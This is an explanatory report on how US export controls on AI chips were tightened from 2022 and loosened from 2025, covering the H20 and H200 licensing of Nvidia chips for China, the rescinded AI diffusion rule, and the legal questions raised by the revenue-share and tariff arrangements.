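# The loosening of US AI chip export controls from 2025 and its effect on the US–China AI race

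## Why do AI chips matter, and how did the US restrict them before 2025?

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips limit who outside the United States can buy the processors used to build and run advanced AI models. Between October 2022 and January 2025, the US government tightened these controls in several rounds, mainly to keep the best chips out of China. From May 2025, it loosened some of them. It dropped a planned worldwide licensing system, then allowed Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to sell China two restricted chips, the H20 and the much faster H200, in return for a share of the revenue.

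People disagree about how the reversal affected the US–China rivalry and about how dangerous that rivalry is. Three terms recur in the debate. The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best US models, in months or in test scores. Race dynamics are the ways rivalry changes how fast developers move and how much risk they accept. Catastrophic risk is the chance that accident, misuse or war causes harm on the scale of mass deaths or permanent loss of human control. Chip sales might narrow the gap, a narrower gap might change race dynamics, and that change might raise or lower catastrophic risk, but each step needs its own evidence.

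### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the work of building or using one is multiplying numbers and adding the results. An AI chip has many processing units that do this arithmetic in parallel, fast memory beside them that holds the parameters, and links to other chips so that thousands can work on one job.

Training sets the model's parameters. The developer repeatedly feeds in huge amounts of text or other data, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the chip computes an answer to a question one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

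Training and inference strain different parts of the chip. In training, the chip works on thousands of tokens at once and uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations, so processing speed is the main limit. In inference, the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every new token and does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so the main limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a paper for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

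Developers need a great deal of computing power, both to train AI models and to run them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the growth in computing power behind a leading training run at 4.2 times a year since 2018, or a doubling about every six months. A developer with slower chips can buy more of them and wire them together, so a country's total computing power depends on the number of its chips as well as their speed. More computing power allows bigger training runs and more experiments. It also lets a company serve more users, or use more computation on each answer, which improves the answers of models that reason at length.

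McGuire goes further, arguing that computing power is the only part of AI in which the US has a clear advantage, and that China is level or ahead in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. That ranking is open to dispute, but chips are the input a government can most easily withhold, because ideas and researchers cross borders far more freely than hardware.

### How export control works

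The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It keeps a list of sensitive items. A company that wants to send a listed item to certain destinations must first apply for an export license, which is government permission to ship it to a given buyer or country.

Companies can export chips that require a license if BIS approves their application, and its decision depends on the review policy that applies. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits against set conditions. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gave examples of how the 2023 rules applied to Nvidia's H100 chip. An application to ship it to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba would probably fail. One for a Saudi subsidiary of the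 French company OVHcloud would probably succeed, because a presumption of approval applied. For a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent, BIS would decide case by case.

So BIS can open or close a market by changing its review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips. It did this for the H200 in January 2026. Until then, the presumption of denial had in effect barred high-end AI chips from China, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

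The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so many of them would fall outside American law if the controls covered only goods that leave the United States. DLA Piper's *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) explains that the foreign direct product rule extends the controls to items from foreign factories that are the "direct product" of US technology, software or plant. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools and design software, so BIS can restrict chips that never enter the United States, including chips that a Chinese company designs and orders from Taiwan. BIS applied the rule to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2020, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts, and then extended it to advanced computing in general. The rule still applied worldwide after BIS revised its chip controls in November 2026, according to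 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The controls of October 2022

The US introduced its first countrywide controls on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that it aimed to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence work and surveillance. BIS also pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the state tries to remove the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces. That policy makes it hard for a seller to know where an item will end up. A countrywide control avoids this problem, but it also blocks civilian buyers.

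Others describe the purpose more broadly. The Congressional Research Service says it is to sustain the American lead in chips and AI and slow China's development of competitive capabilities, and McGuire says it is to maximize the US advantage in AI. Any verdict on the later loosening depends on which purpose is meant, because a chip that serves a Chinese online shop does little to help weapons programs but could still weaken the US lead in AI.

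The 2022 rule required a license for a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, cutting the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. These chips fell below the second threshold and needed no license. By late 2023, the trade publication Tom's Hardware reports, Chinese developers were training AI on the H800 without significant problems, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used it for its language model.

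### The 2023 limits and how to calculate them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips below the 2022 limits could give "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it issued a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which addressed the same military concerns but focused explicitly on the most advanced AI models. The rule dropped the link-speed limit, so chips could no longer avoid the controls by having slower links, and based the control on two other measures.

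One is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry, by convention, counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the chip's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the input numbers. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because its maker quotes the speed for short ones. If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest score counts.

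A chip reaches the TPP limit of 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8 = 4,800) or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16 = 4,800). Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16, which gives a TPP of 2,368 either way. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, for a TPP of 15,832.

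The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimeters. BIS wanted it because a buyer could otherwise replace one powerful chip with several small, efficient ones. A lower TPP limit would have covered those smaller chips too, but CSET points out that it would also have covered gaming chips and obsolete data center chips that the government did not want to control.

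For data center chips, the two measures together produced the following scheme:

- A chip needs a full license, with a presumption of denial for China, if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its density 5.92 or more.
- A chip needs only advance notice to BIS, which then has 25 days to object, if its TPP is from 2,400 up to 4,800 and its density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density from 3.2 up to 5.92.
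- Below those lines the chip controls do not apply.

The 2023 rule also aimed to keep chips from reaching China indirectly. It extended the license requirement to 43 more countries, many of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to purchases anywhere in the world by companies headquartered in China. It did not stop those companies from renting time on chips that others owned.

### How Nvidia fitted the H20 under the limits

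Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, within weeks of the new rule. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Based on figures in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), its density is 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold, compared with 19.4 for the H100.

Dividing TPP by density gives a die area of a little over 800 square millimeters for both chips. The H20 is an H100 with fewer working cores. Nvidia kept the large die and switched much of it off, which made the chip legal by lowering its density. The same speed on half the silicon would have meant a density of 5.8, and BIS would have had 25 days to object to each planned sale.

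Neither measure includes memory, which Nvidia did not reduce on the H20. The table compares the H20 with the H100, the H200 and the B200, a chip from the later Blackwell generation.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 36,000–40,000 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |

The memory figures for the H100 and B200 come from 3DTested's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market*, and those for the H200 come from Nvidia's specifications. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and differs only in its memory. The B200's range covers two published 8-bit speeds. 3DTested lists 4,500 trillion operations per second, while Khan and colleagues count 5,000 trillion for the version in Nvidia's GB200 systems.

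### Weak for training, strong for inference

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's processing performance and 119 percent of its memory bandwidth. Training depends mainly on processing performance, so a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100, plus extra electricity and wiring. Training on H20s is therefore expensive but possible. Tencent's own reports suggest that it may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on them, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.

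For inference, by contrast, the H20 can be faster than the H100. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes in all. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations, two per parameter. The H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and less than half a millisecond to perform the operations. The H100 performs the operations seven times faster but takes 20.9 milliseconds to read the parameters. The H20 therefore produces about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48. The processing power that Nvidia removed from the H20 would have gone unused in this example.

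Real measurements also favor the H20. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20 produces 20 percent more tokens per second at peak than the H100, and has 25 percent less delay between tokens when it serves few users at once. Serving more users together requires more arithmetic, but each reading of the parameters can be used for all of them. In the simplified example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at around 45 simultaneous users. Long conversations shift the advantage back toward the H20, because the chip must also read the stored text of each one.

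When BIS wrote the 2023 limits, selling China chips that were good only at inference seemed tolerable. Then developers began using inference to improve models. The Institute for Progress lists the main ways they do this: models generate synthetic data for training other models, reinforcement learning has a model attempt problems many times and rewards the successful attempts, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 give better answers when they spend more computation on each. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, but only as a separate component, not when it came packaged with a chip such as the H20. The think tank wanted BIS to limit bandwidth itself, alongside TPP and density.

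At the start of 2025, Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a license, while license applications for the H100, H200 and Blackwell chips faced a presumption of denial. In its last days in office that January, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended license requirements for advanced chips worldwide.

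## What was the AI diffusion rule, and what did dropping it change?

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI diffusion rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on January 15, 2025, five days before President Joe Biden left office. Companies had until May 15 to comply. The 2023 controls already covered China and the Gulf states, but customers in India, Malaysia or Poland had needed no license before the rule.

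The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to influence where the largest AI data centers were built. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that under the rule, the infrastructure for training the most advanced models would stay in the United States and closely allied countries.

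### Three groups of countries and a cap

The rule sorted the world into three tiers, which the law firm Covington lists in *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

| Tier | Members | Policy on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and 18 others: ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden), the UK, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand | No license for companies headquartered in the tier, if they certify how they will use the chips |
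| 2 | Every country not in the other tiers, including India, Israel, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 17 of the 27 EU members | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial |
| 3 | China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial, as before |

The cap for each Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. BIS counted processing performance rather than chips, so newer hardware would have used up the cap faster, and the same cap equaled only 20,000 to 22,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s. A government could double its country's cap by giving the US assurances about protecting the chips.

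Several exceptions let buyers avoid the cap. Each buyer outside Tier 3 could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Companies could also move chips freely between factories, packaging plants and warehouses outside Tier 3 to make and store them.

The main route for large data centers was a status called "validated end user". A cloud company from a Tier 1 country could apply for the universal version, which let it build in any Tier 1 or Tier 2 country once BIS had vetted its security. Its chips did not count against the host country's cap. The company had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced computing power in Tier 1 countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in the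 UAE, more than the UAE's basic cap.

Companies from Tier 2 countries could apply only for the national version, which capped each company's computing power in each country. The cap would have allowed about 0.2 gigawatts of chips by 2027, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. Under these terms, the easiest way for the Gulf or India to host a very large AI data center was to have an American company own it.

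### The first control on model weights

Earlier rules covered hardware, and the diffusion rule added an export control on model weights, the parameters set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training, so China could use a copy to run a model trained on chips it was not allowed to buy.

The new classification, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Applications to send such weights to companies headquartered outside Tier 1 faced a presumption of denial. The control also covered models trained abroad on American chips.

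BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. The rule covered a closed model built on an open one only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher.

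The weight control also affected cloud computing. If a Chinese company had rented American chips in Malaysia, trained a model above the threshold and taken the weights home, the cloud provider could have made an unlicensed export of the weights, even though the chips never moved. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes this as an attempt to close a loophole in the chip rules, which did not cover rental.

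### The announcement of May 13, 2025

Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to the law firm O'Melveny, BIS cited industry's concerns that the restrictions suppressed innovation, limited access to world markets and hampered diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. BIS also issued three guidance documents that day, all concerning China.

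One was about Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS considered it likely that the makers of the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had used American technology without the licenses they needed. Under a provision called General Prohibition 10, a company may not deal in an item it knows is connected to an export violation, and BIS's announcement made it hard for companies to claim they didn't know. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework*, the guidance creates a presumption of a violation, which a buyer can rebut by confirming that the supplier had authorization, and BIS will not pursue companies that acquire a chip only to test what it can do. The guidance is therefore less absolute than Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) suggested when it reported that any use of Ascend chips, anywhere in the world, would violate US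 controls.

A second document covered the use of American chips to train Chinese models. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a seller or data center operator must investigate further if it learns that chips will train a model for a Chinese customer. It needs a license if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training for Chinese companies therefore stayed legal. BIS warned, however, that it could blacklist foreign companies for training models that might support those military or weapons uses, even if the companies had broken no rule.

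The third document listed eleven warning signs of diversion, the rerouting of chips to a forbidden buyer. They included customers who had ordered no advanced chips before October 2022, residential delivery addresses, and company websites whose English version differed from the original. BIS also recommended checking who owned a customer and whether the order fitted its business.

In these documents, BIS told companies how it interpreted its existing rules. The documents were not regulations and set no limit on how many chips a country could receive.

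### Unenforced, but still law

The diffusion rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for the next eighteen months, but BIS ignored it. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the May 2025 announcement. GAO published its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on May 12, 2026. It found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect because BIS had not completed the steps needed to rescind it. It also found that a blanket promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress.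 Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. The decision did not lead BIS to start enforcing the diffusion rule.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the diffusion rule had moved an older license requirement, covering Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, to another section of the regulations. Because the text of the regulations did not match how they were enforced, companies asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. On May 31, 2026, BIS answered that it remained fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

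The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It removed the worldwide license requirement that the tiers and caps depended on, several license exceptions, and the 4E091 control on model weights.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule. One is the exception for moving chips between companies that make, package or store them. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which lets BIS add a license requirement for a country or use without first extending its jurisdiction.

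BIS used that authority at once. It set new limits on remote access by Chinese companies and began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to American-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions don't need a license.

### What changed outside China

The May 2025 decision changed nothing for direct sales to China. China was in the diffusion rule's most restricted group, and it faced the same presumption of denial without the rule. Any effect on the US–China race had to come through chips in third countries.

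With the diffusion rule gone, India and most of the larger Southeast Asian economies again had no license requirement. The Gulf states still needed licenses under the 2023 rule, but without a cap, so the US government could decide deal by deal how many chips each Gulf country received.

It soon did so on a large scale. President Donald Trump visited the UAE in the week of the announcement, and the two countries unveiled a partnership to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus there, reportedly with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Five gigawatts is 25 times the limit Steptoe calculated for one non-American company in one country. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell GB300 chips. Even if each chip scored only as much as the slower B200, each approval alone would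 allow 1.26 billion TPP, well over the basic national cap of 790 million.

At least some of these deals would have been possible under the diffusion rule. American cloud companies could have built a good part of the UAE campus as universal validated end users, and a Gulf company could have applied for national validated end user status. But BIS would have had to fit the deals into published limits and security conditions, whereas without the rule the terms depended on negotiation.

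### The case for dropping the rule

Nvidia and several other American technology companies opposed the rule from the start. Perkins Coie thought it contained arguably the most complex export controls BIS had ever written. For example, a universal validated end user had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. The computing power used for leading training runs doubles in about the same time.

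Much of the trade would have avoided the rule's tightest limits. Companies in Tier 1 needed no license for most purchases at home, and 1,700 H100s a year is a large order for an ordinary business. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Steptoe's account of the rescission. The 0.2 gigawatts was one company's allowance in one country, and each country could have hosted several such companies. Steptoe's other article therefore makes the limits look smaller than they were when it compares that figure with the 68 gigawatts of extra power that Goldman Sachs expected AI data centers to need worldwide by 2027.

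The complaint about allies is harder to answer. Poland and Portugal are members of NATO and the EU, yet the rule put them in the same tier as countries with no defense commitment to the US. A German company would have needed a license to move advanced chips from Berlin to Warsaw, even though both cities are in the EU's single market. BIS would probably have approved the license, and Poland could have negotiated a higher cap, but having to ask would still have been a slight.

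Critics also warned that countries short of American chips would buy from competitors, which could help China build a rival industry. Such sales depend on Huawei having chips to spare after supplying Chinese customers. The Ascend guidance also discouraged them, since a foreign company that switched to Huawei would risk American penalties. BIS could have made the same threat with the diffusion rule in place, so the rivalry with Huawei alone did not require it to drop the caps.

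### The case against

A cap limits how many chips can be smuggled through a country, even when the seller's checks fail. The diversion guidance replaced that limit with advice, and a determined smuggler can supply a plausible address and website. The November 2026 rule lends this objection some support. BIS judged that five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" after eighteen months without a cap or a general license requirement. But BIS required licenses for only those five countries and did not restore the whole of Tier 2, which suggests that it thought diversion was concentrated in a few places and the worldwide system was broader than necessary.

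National Law Review concludes that rescission appeared to reopen the rental loophole for Chinese AI development. How much this mattered in 2025 is less clear, because the rule's control on model weights applied only above 10^26 training operations. A Chinese company could have rented American chips for smaller training runs, or to serve models it had already trained, without triggering that control.

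Dropping the rule also removed the limits on how much computing power American companies could place abroad. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out that the administration would have to find another way to get the most advanced data centers built in the United States. In the Gulf, BIS can still attach conditions to each license, but it has the most leverage before the chips ship. Once the chips are running in Abu Dhabi, a foreign government controls the site and its electricity, and the US can withhold future shipments more easily than it can recover those chips.

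## On what terms did the US license the H20 and the H200 for China?

The Trump administration tightened controls on direct sales to China by requiring a license for the H20, a month before it dropped the diffusion rule. It reversed course in July 2025, and by January 2026 it was accepting license applications for the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. The administration sought a share of the sales revenue from both chips.

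### The H20 restriction of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. On April 14, it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

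BIS did this without changing its published limits, because the regulations let it impose a license requirement on an individual company by notifying it. It sent AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, a similar notice about the MI308, which AMD had designed for China. For these two companies, BIS had in effect adopted the limit on memory bandwidth that the Institute for Progress wanted for all companies.

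Nvidia had built up stock of the H20, which was meant only for China, and had committed to buy more. It first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion, then took a write-down (an accounting loss on goods a company no longer expects to sell) of $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended on April 27. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s earlier that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. AMD warned of losses of up to $800 million.

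### The reversal and the 15 percent deal

In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks in which Washington wanted China to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress objected to President Trump negotiating the terms of US export controls with China, as well as to the approval of the two chips. If the government will trade a security control for magnets, China has a reason to restrict something else the next time it wants a control removed.

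BIS began issuing licenses in August. Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China. Trump said on August 11 that the government had first asked for 20 percent.

The payment had no obvious connection to security, since any danger from H20s in China would be the same whether or not Nvidia paid. If the chips posed no danger, there was little reason to require a license. The payment also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales that BIS was supposed to judge on other grounds.

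### Was the deal legal?

Article I of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court has read this strictly. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the government argued that a harbor tax of 0.125 percent of cargo value was a fee for using the ports. The Court unanimously rejected this argument for exports, because the tax depended on the cargo's value and not on how much the exporter had used the port. A charge of 15 percent of revenue has the same flaw, and the government was not offering a service in return.

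The other objection is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, forbids any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. Because the same law authorizes the licenses, BIS could not easily claim an implied power to charge for them.

Defenders had two main replies. They could argue that the payment was voluntary because the companies were free to refuse the deal. But a company that refused would presumably have got no license, which makes the payment look a lot like a tax. The better reply is that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so an H20 shipped straight from there to China never leaves "any State", and the constitutional ban may not apply to it. However, this doesn't address the ban on license fees.

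No court had an easy way to settle the matter. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest right to sue, and they wanted the licenses.

It is unclear whether the government ever received any money. In late August 2025, Nvidia told investors that it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licenses, and that the government had published no regulation requiring the 15 percent payment. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter and would have owed $7.5 million on them. AMD reported about $390 million in MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025 and would have owed about $58 million.

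### The H200 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 percent. BIS implemented the licensing part of the announcement in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS at the Commerce Department, argued in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

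The rule kept the license requirement but allowed case-by-case review if the exporter certified that it met a list of conditions. An exporter could also apply first and promise to supply the certification before shipping, so BIS could approve a sale before seeing all the evidence.

**Performance ceiling.** A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, is well inside both limits. BIS seems to have set these limits to accommodate AMD's MI325X, which by AMD's figures has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The B200 exceeds both limits. But a chip with half the B200's processing and memory would have a TPP of 18,000 to 20,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000, so the ceiling alone would not keep the Blackwell generation out of China.

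**Volume cap.** The rule excludes chips designed only for China because it requires that American customers buy them too. According to BIS's summary, the policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. For each chip, the exporter must also show that the total TPP it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to US customers. A chip designed only for China has no US shipments, so its cap is zero. Nvidia therefore could not repeat its approach with the A800, the H800 and the H20, which it designed for China.

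The H200 cap is looser than it sounds because BIS counts all US shipments since the chip went on sale, so the allowance does not shrink when American customers move to newer chips. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States since launch, it could send 500,000 to China even if US customers had stopped ordering them.

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for the H200 or its other advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that they will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Read literally, this second condition is hard to meet, because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related production lines. When Blackwell chips are scarce, almost any H200 made for China could be said to displace one. BIS can check the exporter's data, but the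 exporter knows far more than BIS about its own production plans. Morgan Lewis expects BIS to examine these claims closely, so it advises companies to keep production forecasts and records of capacity use.

**Testing in the United States.** Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch. BIS described this in its press release as a check on "performance and security", but the rule covers only processing performance, memory and link speed. Nvidia publishes those figures for the H200, and thousands of American customers already use the chip, so the tests were unlikely to reveal much. The requirement did ensure that the chips entered the United States,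 which later mattered for the 25 percent charge.

**Customer checks.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that no company on BIS's blacklist is a party to the sale. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. The conditions refer to BIS's own lists and definitions but do not mention the list of "Chinese military companies" kept by the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), so a company on that list could still qualify.

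**Remote access.** Many of the likely buyers rent out computing power. The exporter must list any intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela or Macau. A buyer that runs a cloud service must prevent military users and blacklisted companies from using the chips. Unless BIS agrees, it must also not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. Morgan Lewis calls these conditions a significant departure from BIS's long-standing position that remote access alone is not an export.

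The condition on weights resembles the control that the administration had stopped enforcing eight months earlier, but it has no threshold for the size of the training run. It is also hard to reconcile with Chinese practice. The rule has no exception for open-weight models, and Alibaba, for instance, runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips shipped from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Beijing than for one in Singapore. These limits keep third-country middlemen out of the licensed trade, but they also put the chips where American officials have the least access. BIS can verify a chip's speed and Nvidia's US sales from within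 the United States, but it depends largely on buyers' reports to learn who is using the chips after delivery.

### How a tariff replaced the revenue share

The rule does not mention the 25 percent. On January 14, 2026, the day before the rule took effect, Trump signed *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation that put a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. H200s going from Taiwan to China had to enter the United States first for testing. As Covington (2026) explains, chips made abroad would presumably incur the tariff at that point, and the importer would have to pay it.

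The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, government, and most consumer and industrial uses. Its main text doesn't mention China, but the tariff applies to few uses other than re-export. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the tariff refund that importers can normally claim on goods they re-export. With drawback, Nvidia could have recovered nearly all the tariff once the chips left for China.

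Trump relied on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. This gave the charge a much firmer legal basis than the 15 percent deal had, because Congress had authorized tariffs of this kind, the Constitution does not forbid taxes on imports, and a tariff is not a fee for a license application.

Routing the H200s through the United States weakened one defense, because every H200 licensed under the rule is an export from an American state, whereas H20s could travel directly from Taiwan to China. A challenger could argue that the tariff is in substance an export tax because it exempts most domestic uses, allows no refund on re-export, and applies to goods that the government requires to enter the country. It would also be odd to treat these imports as a threat to American security when they were only passing through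 to China. As with the H20, though, the companies paying the tariff had little reason to challenge it.

A tariff may also raise less than a revenue share. The 15 percent share applied to what Chinese customers paid, whereas a tariff applies to the value declared at the border, which can be lower than the final price if Nvidia imports the chips before selling them. A 25 percent tariff on a chip sold for $30,000 would raise $7,500 if the chip were declared at that price, but only $5,000 if it were declared at $20,000.

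### Which buyers BIS approved

By May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Reuters reporters Shepardson and Freifeld. In July they reported that the department had also approved three more buyers of Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE.

On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some records of license applications, which are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

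EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the buyers. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. It also approved 75,000 AMD chips each for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 for the ride-hailing company DiDi. BIS seems to have limited how much each seller could supply to each buyer, since the 75,000 figure recurs, although the January rule contains no such limit.

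These allowances were large. At 15,832 TPP each, 75,000 H200s total about 1.19 billion TPP, compared with the diffusion rule's basic cap of 790 million for all of India over three years. But the records, dated May 11, 2026, list the sales as approved but not shipped, and Beijing later held back most imports.

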